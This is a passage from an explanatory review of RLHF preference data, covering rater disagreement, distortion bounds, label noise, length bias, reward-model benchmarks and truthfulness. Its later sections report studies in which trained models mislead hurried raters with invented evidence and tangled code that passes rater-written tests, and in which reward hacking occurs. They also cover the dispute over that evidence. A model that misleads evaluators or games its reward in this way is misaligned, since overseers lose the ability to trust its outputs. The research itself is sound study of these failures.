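A 60–40 split can arise in two different ways. Every rater may choose A 60% of the time, or 60% of raters may always choose A while the other 40% always choose B. The reward model fits a reward gap of 0.41 in both cases. Comparing raters with one another doesn't distinguish the cases either, because two raters drawn at random agree 52% of the time in both.

Asking the same raters again helps distinguish raters who waver from raters in firm camps. Wavering raters who choose one answer 60% of the time repeat their own choice 52% of the time (0.6² + 0.4²), while raters in firm camps repeat theirs every time. Ten raters would usually be enough to tell these extremes apart, since ten wavering raters would all repeat their choices only about once in 700 tries.

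Real raters probably fall somewhere in between. If q is a rater's own chance of choosing A, and q averages 0.6, then

expected self-agreement = 0.52 + 2 × (variance of q)

Suppose raters choose one response over another 60% of the time overall. The variance across raters in their probability of choosing that response is 0 if every rater has the same 60% probability, and 0.24 if 60% of raters always choose it and 40% never do. If raters repeated their own choice 76% of the time when shown the same pair again, the variance would be 0.12, halfway between the two.

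This calculation assumes that only a rater's underlying preference links their first and second choices. A rater who remembers their first choice will seem to have a firmer preference than they do, so the spacing between hidden repeats matters. Consistency, like agreement, does not measure accuracy.

When raters fall into camps with firm preferences, the group may have no overall ranking. Suppose a third of raters rank three answers A, B, C, another third B, C, A, and the rest C, A, B. Each rater is consistent, but two-to-one majorities prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A. *Stackelberg Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) uses a cycle of this kind to show that a reward model's scores depend on which pairs the developer collected. If the data contain many comparisons of A with B and of B with C but few of C with A, the reward model will put A first.

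### How much average value comparisons can lose

Some loss is unavoidable, and Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025) measure how large it can get in *Distortion of AI Alignment*. Their measure, called distortion, is the highest average value that any policy could give users divided by the average value that the trained policy gives them, in the worst case over all possible populations of users. A distortion of 1 means no loss, and a distortion of 2 means that users could get half the average value that was possible.

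Gölz and colleagues assume that each user's values lie between 0 and 1 and that each user chooses by the Bradley-Terry formula with the same firmness k. They also assume an unlimited number of users. If every user makes only one comparison, no method can guarantee a distortion below

(k/2) × (1 + e^−k) / (1 − e^−k)

When k is 1, a user picks an answer worth 1 over an answer worth 0 about 73% of the time, and the minimum distortion is 1.08. When k is 5, the user picks the better answer 99% of the time, and the minimum distortion is about 2.5. The minimum rises as users become more decisive, for the same reason as in the 60–40 example.

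The proof uses a population in which comparisons don't distinguish the best answer from the rest. For example, let k be 5 and suppose that 20% of users value one special answer at 1 and everything else at 0, while the other 80% value the special answer at 0 and everything else at 0.1. Every answer, including the special one, then wins almost exactly half of its comparisons, even though the special answer has an average value of 0.20 and the others 0.08. A developer who sees only these even splits cannot identify the special answer, and with many possible answers, a guess will almost certainly miss.

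RLHF always does worse than this limit in the worst case, and so does DPO, which is equivalent to RLHF in this analysis. Nash learning from human feedback (NLHF) reaches the limit exactly. It looks for a mix of answers that no other permitted mix would beat in a head-to-head vote, and it does this without scores.

RLHF can do far worse when training must keep the model close to its starting point. Suppose nearly all the comparisons pit answer A or answer B against a popular answer C. Most users like A a little and B not at all, but a tiny minority loves B. B then beats C slightly more often than A does, so it gets a higher score. If the starting model almost never produces C and training can't move it far enough to do so, training can only favor A or B, and it favors B. In examples like this, distortion grows exponentially with k. The example, from Gölz and colleagues, relies on a mismatch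 between the answers in the comparisons and the answers the starting model tends to give. They leave open how badly RLHF can do without that mismatch.

### Replies to the distortion result

The limit of 2.5 at k = 5 applies when each user makes one comparison and everyone gets an answer from the same model policy. Two papers from October 2026 relax these conditions.

In *How Many Repeated Pairwise Comparisons Are Needed for Ranking under Heterogeneity?*, Aiyer and Shao (2026) let each user compare the same pair several times on the same task. A developer can then estimate how firmly each user prefers one option, convert that to a difference in value, and average the differences. In the 60–40 example with k = 5, the larger group chooses A 62% of the time, which converts to a difference of 0.1 in favour of A. The smaller group chooses A 1% of the time, which converts to a difference of 0.9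 in favour of B. The average is 0.3 in favour of B, which is correct.

The number of repeats per user does not have to be large. When the gap in average value between two options shrinks from 0.1 to 0.01, the simplest method needs about 100 times as many repeats, but the best methods need only about twice as many. Aiyer and Shao prove that no method can improve on the best methods' rate. Few existing datasets contain any repeats. In an early release of data from Chatbot Arena, 90,000 users cast 240,000 votes, an average of fewer than three each, and those votes covered different prompts.

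Aiyer and Shao's result also depends on k being known and on each repeat being a fresh, independent draw. A person who remembers their earlier choice, or who always picks the answer they like slightly better, gives the same label every time, so the method would treat a slight preference as a strong one. Gölz and colleagues allow for repeats that match perfectly and find that more comparisons per user do not remove the distortion for RLHF or NLHF.

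Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026), in *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*, keep one comparison per user but let the model give different answers to different groups. This would solve the Pell Grant problem if the chatbot knew each student's income. Training separately for each group is easy when the groups don't overlap, but someone who is a student, a parent and a nurse still gets only one answer. Their method achieves the limit for all groups at once, even when they overlap. When nearly everyone in a group has the same favourite answer and the model can change enough to give it, the group's distortion approaches 1.

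They tested the method on people's ratings of four coffees, using the ratings to simulate one comparison per person. The group that fared worst had an average distortion of 1.08, against 1.28 with NLHF, which means it got about 93% of the value of its best fixed choice instead of 78%. Even 1.28 is mild compared with the worst cases in theory, but choosing among four coffees is much simpler than choosing among the answers an assistant could give.

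Not everyone will accept average value as the goal. *The Sign Estimator* (2025) defends it by arguing that widely accepted axioms justify adding up users' values. But adding them requires a scale on which a value of 1 means the same for every person, and comparisons can't provide one. Average value also measures what people want from an answer, and they may want one that is false. If everyone in a group prefers the friendly, false explanation of winter, a method that gives them that explanation has a distortion of 1, the best possible score.

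### When several answers are acceptable

A forced choice always produces a winner, even when the rater would have been happy with either answer. Chua, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden Consensus*, studied how often this hides support for other answers. They asked 20 Malaysians to judge answers to 107 prompts about subjects such as religion, language and work. Each prompt had three answers from different language models, and three participants marked each answer as acceptable or not and gave a short written reason.

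On 85 of the 107 prompts (79%), at least two answers were acceptable to a majority of the raters. Chua and colleagues conclude that a reward model trained to pick one winner would discard answers that reflect legitimate local viewpoints. Their opening example is the date of Malaysia's independence. A person could reasonably defend either 1957, when Malaya became independent, or 1963, when Malaysia was formed with the addition of Sabah, Sarawak and Singapore.

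But the 79% would be expected even if there were no shared viewpoints at all. Participants accepted 625 of the 963 answers they judged, or 64.9%. Suppose every judgement were an independent draw with that probability. An answer would then win over at least two of its three raters with probability

0.649³ + 3 × 0.649² × 0.351 ≈ 0.717

and the chance that at least two of a prompt's three answers would do so is

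0.717³ + 3 × 0.717² × 0.283 ≈ 0.805

That comes to about 86 of the 107 prompts, compared with the 85 that Chua and colleagues found. Their stricter test gives a similar result. Two or more answers had unanimous support on 23 prompts, compared with about 20 expected from independent draws.

Chua and colleagues also report that choosing a single winner distorts the support for each answer. Answer A won on 57 prompts, B on 36 and C on 14, although B had slightly more total acceptances than A. But 44 prompts had a tie for first place, and the paper describes its tie-breaking rule only as arbitrary or dependent on the implementation. If ties went to the earlier letter, independent draws would give A about 56 wins, B 31 and C 19, so the tie-breaking rule could account for most of A's lead.

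The participants may still have shared viewpoints, since real differences of outlook could produce the same totals. Their written reasons are better evidence. On a question about solidarity with Gaza at work, for example, all three raters accepted a practical answer, and two also accepted one that balanced moral principle against career obligations. To show that such reasons reflect distinct viewpoints, researchers would need to find the same people accepting the same kinds of answer across many prompts.

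The study's format still has an advantage over comparisons, because it records when a participant accepts all of the answers or none of them. Participants judged a prompt's three answers in 321 cases, accepting all three in 85 and rejecting all three in 6. A developer who had asked only which answer was best would have recorded a winner in all 91 of those cases.

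## What reward models learn from disputed and mistaken labels

When raters split over two answers, a reward model that fits their labels well should give both answers similar scores. Zhang and colleagues tested this by training reward models on MultiPref and HelpSteer2, the two datasets in which they had counted diverging preferences. They started from Llama-3-8B-Instruct, an open model from Meta. They trained one version on only the majority's choice for each pair and another on every rater's label, so a three-to-one split gave the second version three examples in one direction and one in the other.

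For about 500 held-out pairs from each dataset, Zhang and colleagues used the Bradley-Terry formula to calculate the chance, implied by the model's scores, that a rater would prefer the higher-scored answer. This measures how strongly the model favors one answer, whether or not that answer is better. The table gives the averages for MultiPref. The 74 pairs in the third row are among the 178 above them.

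| Test pairs in MultiPref | Number | Trained on majority labels | Trained on all labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| No rater rejected the majority's choice | 127 | 0.79 | 0.67 |
| Diverging preferences | 178 | 0.80 | 0.66 |
| Raters significantly preferred opposite answers | 74 | 0.82 | 0.69 |
| Most raters called a tie | 141 | 0.66 | 0.58 |

Both models were about as decisive on diverging pairs as on pairs where raters agreed. The one trained on majority labels looks overconfident. Four raters can't split more unevenly than three to one and still diverge, yet its average was 0.80. (Some of these pairs may have had a clear winner and one careless vote, in which case the confidence was reasonable.)

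Training on all the labels made the model less decisive on all pairs. An average of 0.66 is sensible for pairs that split raters three to one or two to two, but the model's average was almost the same for pairs where no rater dissented. Its scores reflected how often raters disagree but barely showed which pairs they disagree on. The HelpSteer2 model separated the two groups slightly better, averaging 0.72 on high-agreement pairs and 0.68 on diverging ones.

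### Predicting where raters will disagree

Zhang and colleagues also measured how well a reward model can identify the disputed pairs, using the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC). This is the probability that a method ranks a random pair with significantly diverging preferences as more disputed than a random pair without them. A method that guesses randomly would score 0.5, and a perfect one would score 1.

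The gap between an ordinary reward model's scores for two responses, which would naturally be small when raters disagree, was useless for detecting disputes. At detecting disputes this way, the model trained on majority labels scored 0.46 on MultiPref and 0.48 on HelpSteer2. Two much larger reward models from other developers scored 0.49 and 0.40 on MultiPref, so the small size of Zhang and colleagues' models is probably not the reason.

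Their alternative is a distributional reward model, which gives each answer an average score and a spread, much like the one Siththaranjan and colleagues trained. The difference between two answers' scores therefore also has a spread, which the model uses to predict labels. A difference within 0.5 of zero counts as a tie, one between 0.5 and 1.5 as a slight preference, and anything larger as a significant one. Suppose A's average score is 0.5 above B's. If the standard deviation of the difference is 0.5, the model predicts that 48% of raters will call a tie and 48% will slightly prefer A. If the standard deviation is 2, it predicts that 31% will significantly prefer A and 16% will significantly prefer B. An ordinary reward model gives only the gap of 0.5, so it can't distinguish these cases.

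The distributional model scored 0.62 on MultiPref and 0.58 on HelpSteer2, and chose the raters' preferred answer as often as the ordinary models did. On HelpSteer2, a version that predicts how many raters will give each score from 1 to 5 reached 0.65. It treats an answer as divisive if a 1 and a 5 are both likely.

Zhang and colleagues correctly describe the improvement as 0.16, but on MultiPref about a quarter of it only brings the method up to the level of guessing. The score of 0.62 also has a margin of error of 0.07 or 0.08, because the test set has only 74 significantly diverging pairs. The method is better than nothing for choosing which pairs to send to more raters, but it would miss many disputes.

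As in that earlier work, a wide spread of scores suggests that raters disagree but doesn't explain why. If every rater missed the same error, the model would learn a narrow spread around the wrong score.

### Labels flipped at random

Researchers can study labeling mistakes more directly by adding them to a preference dataset. They swap the chosen and rejected answers in some of the pairs, then measure how much worse the trained model gets.

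Random swaps should do surprisingly little damage. If a share ε of labels flips regardless of what the answers say, an answer that would have won a share p of the comparisons wins

0.5 + (1 − 2ε)(p − 0.5)

If 20% of labels are flipped, a 73–27 split becomes about 64–36, and the fitted gap between the two responses' scores falls from 0.99 to 0.57. The preferred response still scores higher until half the labels are flipped.

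The experiments fit this prediction well. *Aligning to Illusions* (2026) describes reward models trained on Anthropic's helpful-and-harmless data with up to half the labels swapped. Accuracy was not very sensitive to the swaps, but the average gap between the scores of chosen and rejected answers shrank quickly. For one small model, the gap halved when 16% of labels were swapped, and for a larger one, at 33%. For a 73–27 split, the formula predicts that it would halve at about 24%.

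*Towards Data-Centric RLHF* (2024) had already found that reward model accuracy was largely unaffected until 30–40% of labels were flipped. On UltraFeedback, a dataset with labels from AI models, flipping 30% of the labels improved the reward model's calibration by making it less overconfident. The measured mismatch between its predicted probabilities and the outcomes fell from 0.183 to 0.086.

A smaller gap does not have to ruin the assistant, because a developer who knew about the noise could compensate by lowering the KL penalty β. Training depends on the gap divided by β, so halving every gap has the same effect as doubling β.

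Noise makes labelling more expensive. To measure a close split as accurately as with clean labels, a developer needs roughly 1/(1 − 2ε)² times as many labels, where ε is the flip rate. That is 2.8 times as many at a flip rate of 20% and 6.3 times as many at 30%. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) reports an experiment in which noise changed 33.6% of 300,000 labels. The trend found with clean labels persisted, but the results fitted it a little less closely. The researchers suspect that more comparisons are needed to average out the noise.

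Wrong labels also reduce accuracy on difficult pairs before easy ones. In *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026), a reward model scored 80% on RewardBench, a widely used test, after researchers replaced a quarter of its training labels with random ones, and 76% after they replaced half. A random label is still right about half the time, so replacing half the labels is roughly like flipping a quarter of them. With 75% random labels, the model still got 87% of ordinary chat questions right but only 55% of the hard ones, barely better than chance. An average over both kinds of question would hide how little the model had learned about the hard ones.

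In all these experiments, the "clean" labels already contain mistakes. *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (2026) estimates that 39% of the labels in Anthropic's data are noisy, although such an estimate can easily count honest disagreement as error. The experiments show the effect of adding random mistakes to the raters' own mistakes, which may not be random.

### Errors that point the same way

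Suppose raters compare 1,000 pairs, each with a true and a false answer, and get 200 of them wrong. If the mistakes are random, the true answer wins about 80% of the time in every kind of pair. But if all 200 mistakes fall among the 250 pairs in which the false answer is friendlier, the false answer wins 80% of the time on those pairs, and the reward model learns to put friendliness ahead of accuracy when the two conflict. Collecting more labels from similar raters would reinforce this preference.

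A small number of labels can teach a bias like this. In *From Lists to Emojis* (2024), a reward model trained on ordinary data preferred answers with lists 51% of the time. The researchers then added pairs in which only the preferred answer had a list. These pairs made up 0.7% of the data and raised the model's preference for lists to 77.5%. The original model was almost neutral on lists, so the rest of the data did not counteract the added pairs. A bias that contradicts most of the other labels would presumably be harder to introduce. In *Towards Data-Centric RLHF*, by contrast, random errors did not affect accuracy much until 30–40% of the labels were flipped.

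Errors can also cluster in certain kinds of pairs without always favouring the same kind of answer. Xu, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *When Human Preferences Flip*, simulated this for direct preference optimisation (DPO) by flipping labels according to features such as answer length and how predictable the text was. One type of pair might have nearly all its labels reversed while another had none. With 40% of labels flipped this way, a small model's accuracy on clean UltraFeedback pairs was only 52%. The random flips in the earlier experiments did less harm, but those experiments used other models and mostly trained separate reward models. The DPO study's main results don't include random flips at the same rates, so they can't show how much of the damage comes from clustering.

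Working under the same conditions could be enough to make human raters err in the same direction. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) argues that if a shared influence affects raters most on certain kinds of prompts, the reward model would learn its effects. In the paper's example, the influence shifts an even split to 53–47. An audit of agreement would not detect this, because two raters would agree 50.2% of the time instead of 50%. But training can widen a split of this size, as it did in the earlier example of an error that most raters miss.

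Some consistent errors are harmless. *Beyond Binary Preferences* also tested a systematic shift in the rating scale, and the reward model hardly changed. If every rater scores every answer a point too high, the comparison between two answers stays the same. A consistent error can lead a reward model to score a feature too highly only if the error favours answers with that feature.

The assistant also has to be able to exploit the error. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of training with automatic checkers, cites a case in which leaky tests for programming exercises inflated the model's reward without changing its accuracy on new problems. Wrong reference answers copied from the model's own typical mistakes did more harm, lowering average accuracy in mathematics by 1.5 percentage points when 10% of the reference answers were wrong and by 9.8 points when all were.

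*Breaking the Self-Confirming Loop* (2025) supports this with experiments in which a model rewards its own answers. At the same overall error rate, errors that depended on the model's own outputs did much more damage than independent errors, and rewarding wrong answers did more damage than failing to reward right ones. If raters like a confident falsehood, it gets a high reward despite being wrong, and the assistant can learn to produce more like it. But these studies used automatic rewards for tasks with checkable answers, so the sizes of the effects may not carry over to human comparisons.

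### Correcting labels during training

Several recent methods try to find mistaken labels during training. In *PLC-DPO*, Cho, Ahn and Yun (2026) use the model's developing preferences as evidence of whether each label is correct. If those preferences strongly match a label, compared with other recent pairs, the method treats the label as correct. If they strongly contradict it, the method mostly reverses the label, and if the evidence is weak, it treats the pair more like a tie. Across 57 combinations of datasets, models and benchmarks, the resulting models beat ordinary DPO in 60.5% of comparisons on average, against 55.5% for the next-best method.

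*Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) reports that, even with up to 30% of labels flipped at random, its method produced a model that beat one trained by ordinary DPO on the original labels. The method must therefore do more than undo the added flips. It may also correct mistakes in the original dataset, or help for some unrelated reason. A reward model judged these comparisons, so the results may partly reflect that model's biases.

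This kind of correction works best when most of the labels are right. If most raters prefer the friendly, false explanation of winter, the model learns to score it higher, and an astronomer's vote for the correct one then looks like the mistake. Cho and colleagues report good results on their checks for self-confirmation, and their method coped with deliberately flipped labels. But flipped labels stand out because they conflict with the rest of the data, whereas an error that most raters share does not.

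### Length and formatting

Length is the best-documented feature that reward models learn to overvalue. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) collects evidence that longer answers are more common among the chosen answers in preference datasets, and that RLHF can greatly amplify even a slight imbalance. *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (2026) cites research that found similar biases towards exclamation marks and bold text.

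The reward model may have learned a preference that raters did not hold, since the people in the experiment by Bharadwaj and colleagues did not generally favour padding. If longer answers tend to be more informative, a reward model that judges information poorly can still predict many of the labels from length. Noise in the labels seems to make it rely on length more. In *Aligning to Illusions*, the correlation between length and reward rose from 0.16 with the original labels to 0.39 with half of them swapped. Swapping half the labels at random leaves no information in them, so that model's preference for length must have come from somewhere else, such as the language model it started from.

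Developers can't just remove the effect of length, because the longer answer is sometimes better. *Reward Bias Substitution* cites two methods that weakened the link between length and reward. Both also lowered overall accuracy and more than doubled the failure rate on prompts where raters had good reason to want a longer answer. The paper also argues that correcting one bias can redirect training towards another, because a reward model usually relies on several superficial features.

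### Tests that set style against correctness

Testing whether a trained reward model follows style or substance requires pairs of answers in which the two conflict. RM-Bench, a test with about 1,330 items on chat, safety, mathematics and programming, was built to include such pairs. According to *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025), GPT-4o wrote the good answer for each chat item, and researchers made the bad one by inserting an error, sometimes by changing a single word.

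Each answer comes in three styles: short and plain, longer, and longer with formatting. Pairing every version of the right answer with every version of the wrong one gives nine comparisons per item. According to *Patterning in Practice* (2026), a comparison is easy if the right answer has the more elaborate style and hard if the wrong answer does. The remaining comparisons match in style. For the two explanations of winter, a hard comparison would pair two plain sentences about the tilt of the Earth's axis with a long, well-formatted account of the Earth's distance from the sun.

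A reward model that always picked the more elaborate answer would get every easy comparison right, because the better answer there is the more elaborate one, and every hard comparison wrong, because the worse answer is. In *Beyond Binary Preferences*, the model trained with 25% random labels showed a weaker form of this pattern. It was right on 86% of easy comparisons, 68% of those with matching styles and 43% of hard ones. Its overall score of 65% is too coarse to show that it did worse than guessing on the hard comparisons. This was an experimental model with deliberately damaged labels, so the best current reward models should do better.

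*BiasReducer* (2026) adds a test built from real votes between AI answers. It uses pairs in which the voter chose the shorter answer, and the other answer was at least 1.3 times as long and had at least as much formatting. This test is closer to how people use an assistant than tests with inserted errors are. But the voter's choice is the only standard for which answer is better, and a voter can prefer a short answer that is false.

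### Tests of factual accuracy

The best reward models now score close to the maximum on the original RewardBench, so it no longer distinguishes between them. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) is a harder version with 1,865 prompts, including 475 on factual accuracy. The reward model has to score the one accurate answer above three inaccurate ones, so guessing gets 25%.

Some of the inaccurate answers contain natural mistakes. For others, Malik and colleagues told a model to make subtle factual errors. Two language models then judged each answer separately, and the researchers kept only the answers on which both gave the same verdict.

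In the 2025 results, LMUnit, a judge with 72 billion parameters, had the best factuality score at 87.2%. Skywork-Reward-V2, the best reward model overall, scored 84.6%. Some general assistants did worse as judges, with 75.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 67.4% for Gemini 2.5 Flash, though Claude Opus 4 scored 82.7%. *Beyond Rubrics* (2026) reports only 44% to 45% for several judges with 4 to 8 billion parameters that score answers against written criteria. Their size probably explains much of the difference, but Skywork's model also has only 8 billion parameters.

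These scores are lower than they would be in an ordinary comparison of two answers. A model that scores the correct answer above all three wrong ones 84.6% of the time must score it above any one of them at least that often, and would do so about 95% of the time on average if its mistakes on the three were independent. Reward models can therefore detect many factual errors, including some that hurried raters would probably miss. They can do this because they start from language models that already know a great deal.

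The test can't show how reward models handle errors that also fool language models, because it counts an answer as inaccurate only if both judge models notice the falsehood. If only one notices it, the test leaves the answer out, and if neither does, the test labels it accurate.

Reward models did worse on JudgeBench, which pairs correct with incorrect answers to difficult problems in areas such as mathematics and programming. According to *HelpSteer3-Preference*, the best reward model in May 2025 chose the correct answer only 64.3% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

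None of these scores shows what the reward model learned from human comparisons. Malik and colleagues trained their own reward models on two collections of preference data and found that one was better for factual accuracy and the other for safety and staying on topic. In mathematics, the starting model mattered most. Small reward models based on Qwen 2.5, a model family strong in mathematics, beat reward models ten times their size. To test the influence of raters, researchers would need to train two reward models from the same starting model on the same pairs, one with labels from lay raters and the other with labels from careful fact-checkers.

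### From a test score to a trained assistant

A reward model's test score is a good guide to how well it will perform if it is used only to choose among finished answers. Malik and colleagues had an assistant write 16 answers to each prompt and used each of 113 reward models to pick the best one. The reward models' scores on RewardBench 2 correlated at 0.87 with the quality of the answers they picked.

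The scores were much less useful for predicting the results of training. Malik and colleagues used 17 reward models to train the same assistant with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a standard algorithm for RLHF. The assistant averaged 54.1 on nine tasks before this training. Reward models that scored anywhere from 49.8 to 68.5 on RewardBench 2 raised its average to about the same level, close to the 60.3 that DPO achieved with the same preference data. Some of the highest-scoring reward models improved the assistant little, because they came from a different line of models than the assistant.

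Accuracy does not always predict behaviour with DPO either. Xu, Ye and colleagues measured both for a one-billion-parameter model. In the table below, accuracy is the share of clean test pairs the model ranks correctly. The win rate is how often an AI judge preferred the model's answers after preference training to its answers before, so a rate below 50% means training made the answers worse.

| Labels flipped | UltraFeedback, accuracy | UltraFeedback, win rate | HH_Golden, accuracy | HH_Golden, win rate |
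|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 68% | 67% | 99% | 87% |
| 10% | 62% | 60% | 94% | 34% |
| 20% | 59% | 56% | 84% | 30% |
| 30% | 55% | 65% | 73% | 21% |
| 40% | 52% | 64% | 59% | 27% |

On HH_Golden, a version of Anthropic's harmlessness data in which GPT-4 rewrote the chosen answers, flipping 10% of the labels lowered accuracy by only five percentage points but turned a large improvement into a large deterioration. On UltraFeedback, by contrast, the model trained with 40% of labels flipped could rank answers hardly better than chance, yet the AI judge still preferred its writing to the original. The UltraFeedback run with no flipped labels used a larger and less filtered training set, so its comparison with the first flipped run is inexact, but that doesn't explain why the judge's preference for the model's writing later rose. That preference may have depended on something about the style of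 the answers that had little to do with the labels.

One reason for the gap between test and training is that training leads the assistant to answers the labels never covered. Yan and colleagues showed this in a toy model with eight prompts and eight possible answers, one of them right for each prompt. A perfect rater compared the right answer with two randomly chosen wrong ones, so five wrong answers per prompt never appeared in a comparison. Every label was correct, but the reward model still gave some answers the wrong scores, and the assistant trained on it learned to give wrong answers. Yan and colleagues fixed this in the toy model by training three more reward models and giving weight to the lowest score, which helps when the models score an answer missing from the comparisons differently. If all the models learned the same mistake from the same raters, even the lowest score would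 be too high.

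## Whether training on preferences makes assistants less truthful

Preference training may not make an assistant less truthful overall, even if the reward model overrates some false answers, because raters often prefer the true answer and training can also correct errors. To measure the net effect, researchers have to test the same model before and after preference training, using questions whose correct answers were established without relying on hurried raters.

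In the best-known and most disputed test of this kind, *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) concluded that training made their models better at convincing people but no better at the tasks. Other researchers later found that the model could not have answered most of the reading questions, because the code had cut off the text it needed.

### An experiment with hurried raters

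Wen and colleagues chose two tasks with known answers. In the reading task, a model picked one of two answers to a question about a long story or article and argued for its choice. In the programming task, the model wrote a program, which counted as correct only if it passed every test supplied with the problem (34 on average). Wen and colleagues used PPO to train models with seven billion parameters, which was small even in 2024.

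Wen and colleagues used three rewards, and only one came from ordinary preference data. It was a reward model for the reading task, fitted to 38,716 comparisons from Chatbot Arena. A second reward model for the same task imitated people who had judged whether single answers were correct, with no time limit. The third reward, for programming, used no human labels and was given to programs that passed the two simplest tests. The researchers chose this stand-in for human raters because raters in a pilot study had checked each program with an average of 2.4 simple tests.

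Thirty-five experienced readers and 10 students with programming experience judged outputs from before and after training, without knowing which were which. The readers had three minutes for each answer, with the story in front of them, and the students had ten minutes for each program, which they could run on their own tests. Both groups earned more for correct verdicts.

| Task and source of the reward | Rise in approval | Raters' verdicts that were wrong | Wrong outputs that raters accepted |
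|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, judgements of correctness | 6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Reading, Chatbot Arena comparisons | 9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming, two simple tests | 14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Correctness barely changed in any of the three settings. In one, raters ended up wrong more often than if they had guessed at random.

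The last column covers only questions that the model got wrong both before and after training, roughly 100 in each setting. Increases of 18 to 24 points in samples of that size are unlikely to be due to chance, although the programming result depends on ten students and only narrowly passes a standard significance test (p = 0.049). The raters put in no less effort, spending slightly longer on programs from the trained model (558 seconds against 540).

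The average text in the reading task is about 5,000 tokens (word fragments) long, which would take most people about 15 minutes to read. Raters with three minutes had to rely heavily on the model's argument. Before training, the model sometimes started by arguing for one answer and ended up defending the other. After training, its arguments were more consistent and its invented evidence was more believable. In one case, it supported a wrong answer about open-access journals with made-up statistics, which the rater cited as a reason to agree.

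After training, the model's programs were harder to read, with fewer helper functions and more tangled logic. One of them passed every test its rater wrote but 26.8% of the official tests, compared with 58.3% for the untrained model's attempt.

### The missing stories

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll originally wanted to build on this experiment, but when they examined its code, they found that neither reward model in the reading task was given the story (*Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, 2026). Each received only the question, the two possible answers and the argument, so it could reward an argument for sounding right but couldn't check it against the story.

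The code cut the prompt to 482 tokens, about a tenth of the average text, so the model in training received only the beginning of the story. Chandna and colleagues used GPT-4o to check whether the shortened stories still contained enough information to answer the questions, and it judged that 86–88% did not.

A model in that position can do little but guess. When Chandna and colleagues reran the original code, the trained model gave the same letter about 98% of the time, A in some runs and B in others. It is therefore unsurprising that correctness did not improve.

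They next repeated the reading task with the Chatbot Arena reward and gave the full story to both the model and the reward model. This required replacing Llama 2 with Llama 3.1, which can read much longer prompts. They also had the model justify its answer before choosing it. Accuracy rose from 49%, about what guessing would achieve, to 72%. (A training curve in their appendix runs from 36% to 70%.)

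To separate the effect of the missing text from that of their other changes, Chandna and colleagues reintroduced the original cuts but kept Llama 3.1 and the new format. Accuracy stayed near chance, so the model needed the story to learn the task. But accuracy did not fall the way it had when they reran the original code. They write that the missing information was entirely responsible for the reward hacking, but this control undercuts that claim, because the reward hacking they meant disappeared while the information was still missing.

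Chandna and colleagues also define reward hacking narrowly, as a rising reward with *falling* accuracy. In the control, the reward rose while accuracy stayed near chance, which is much closer to what Wen and colleagues reported. Only human raters could judge whether the arguments had also become more convincing, and Chandna and colleagues did not repeat that part of the study.

Their rerun covers one of the three settings. They expect the other reading reward to have the same problem, since that reward model was not given the story either. They found a milder version in the programming setting, where about a third of the problem descriptions were cut short and solutions were limited to 384 tokens. The limit could have pushed the model towards dense, unreadable code, but they did not retrain the programming model to test this. Their prompts for the reading task also describe a checker that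 shows the reward model whether each quotation appears in the story, and few raters get that kind of help.

According to Chandna and colleagues, the original team replied that limited information was part of the design, because human raters work under similar limits. The first author also pointed to earlier experiments in which human judges lacked the full story. Chandna and colleagues answer that those judges had other aids, and that the paper never mentions the cuts. (A table in its appendix does list the training inputs without a story, but a reader could easily take that for shorthand.)

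The reply is more convincing about the reward model than about the model in training. Many raters judge answers they have no time to check, but developers don't normally ask a model about a document while withholding most of it. The closest ordinary case is probably a question about an obscure fact that neither the model nor the rater knows, and the experiment may be better evidence about such questions than about reading.

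The two teams agree on more than their papers' titles suggest. Chandna and colleagues accept that training on human feedback creates an incentive to mislead people, and say that this has already happened in systems trained on user feedback. They also don't dispute that raters accepted more wrong outputs after the training Wen and colleagues used. But they doubt that Wen and colleagues measured how strong the incentive is when developers use paid raters and a sound training setup.

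### Truthfulness scores before and after training

Tests of general knowledge avoid the problem of missing documents. In *More RLHF, More Trust?*, Li, Krishna and Lakkaraju (2024) trained four small models on about 100,000 of Anthropic's human comparisons and tested them on TruthfulQA, 817 questions that can prompt a model to repeat common falsehoods. The models had to pick the true answer from four or five options, and their accuracy fell by 25% on average after training.

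That figure is probably a relative change, like the paper's other percentages, so a drop from 28% to 21% would match it. Random guessing would score between 20% and 25% on such a test, so models this small may not have been very truthful to begin with.

Most of the drop in truthfulness came during supervised fine-tuning (SFT), when Li and colleagues trained each model to imitate the chosen answers. They applied PPO or DPO, which learn from comparisons, after that. The raters' labels determined which answers the model imitated in SFT, but imitating the rejected ones might have been just as harmful. The experiment didn't include a model trained on the rejected answers, so it can't separate the effect of the raters' choices from the effect of imitating this kind of conversation.

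Other studies, cited in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025), found that RLHF, DPO and AI feedback all reduced some false claims, including conspiracy theories and common misconceptions. The improvement may depend on what raters know, since most can recognise a famous conspiracy theory but few would notice a wrong date in the life of a minor politician.

A model can also become less truthful without losing any of the information it has learned. *Machine Bullshit* (2025) calls this indifference to truth and reports that it emerged systematically in versions of Llama 2 and Llama 3 trained with RLHF. A multiple-choice test might not detect it.

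### Confidence without accuracy

If a well-calibrated model gives 100 answers a probability of 70% each, about 70 of them are correct. OpenAI's plots, which Kalai and colleagues reprint, show that GPT-4 was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions after pretraining and less well calibrated after reinforcement learning.

The training objective itself causes some loss of calibration, even if raters make no mistakes. Suppose a pretrained model assigns probabilities of 50%, 30% and 20% to three possible answers to a question, and its top answer to questions like this is right half the time. Because the reward model started from a similar language model, it also favors the top answer, scoring it 0.2 points above the other two. With the KL penalty β at 0.1, training to the exact optimum multiplies the top answer's odds against each alternative by e², or about 7.4. The model then gives that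 answer a probability of 88%, although it is still right half the time.

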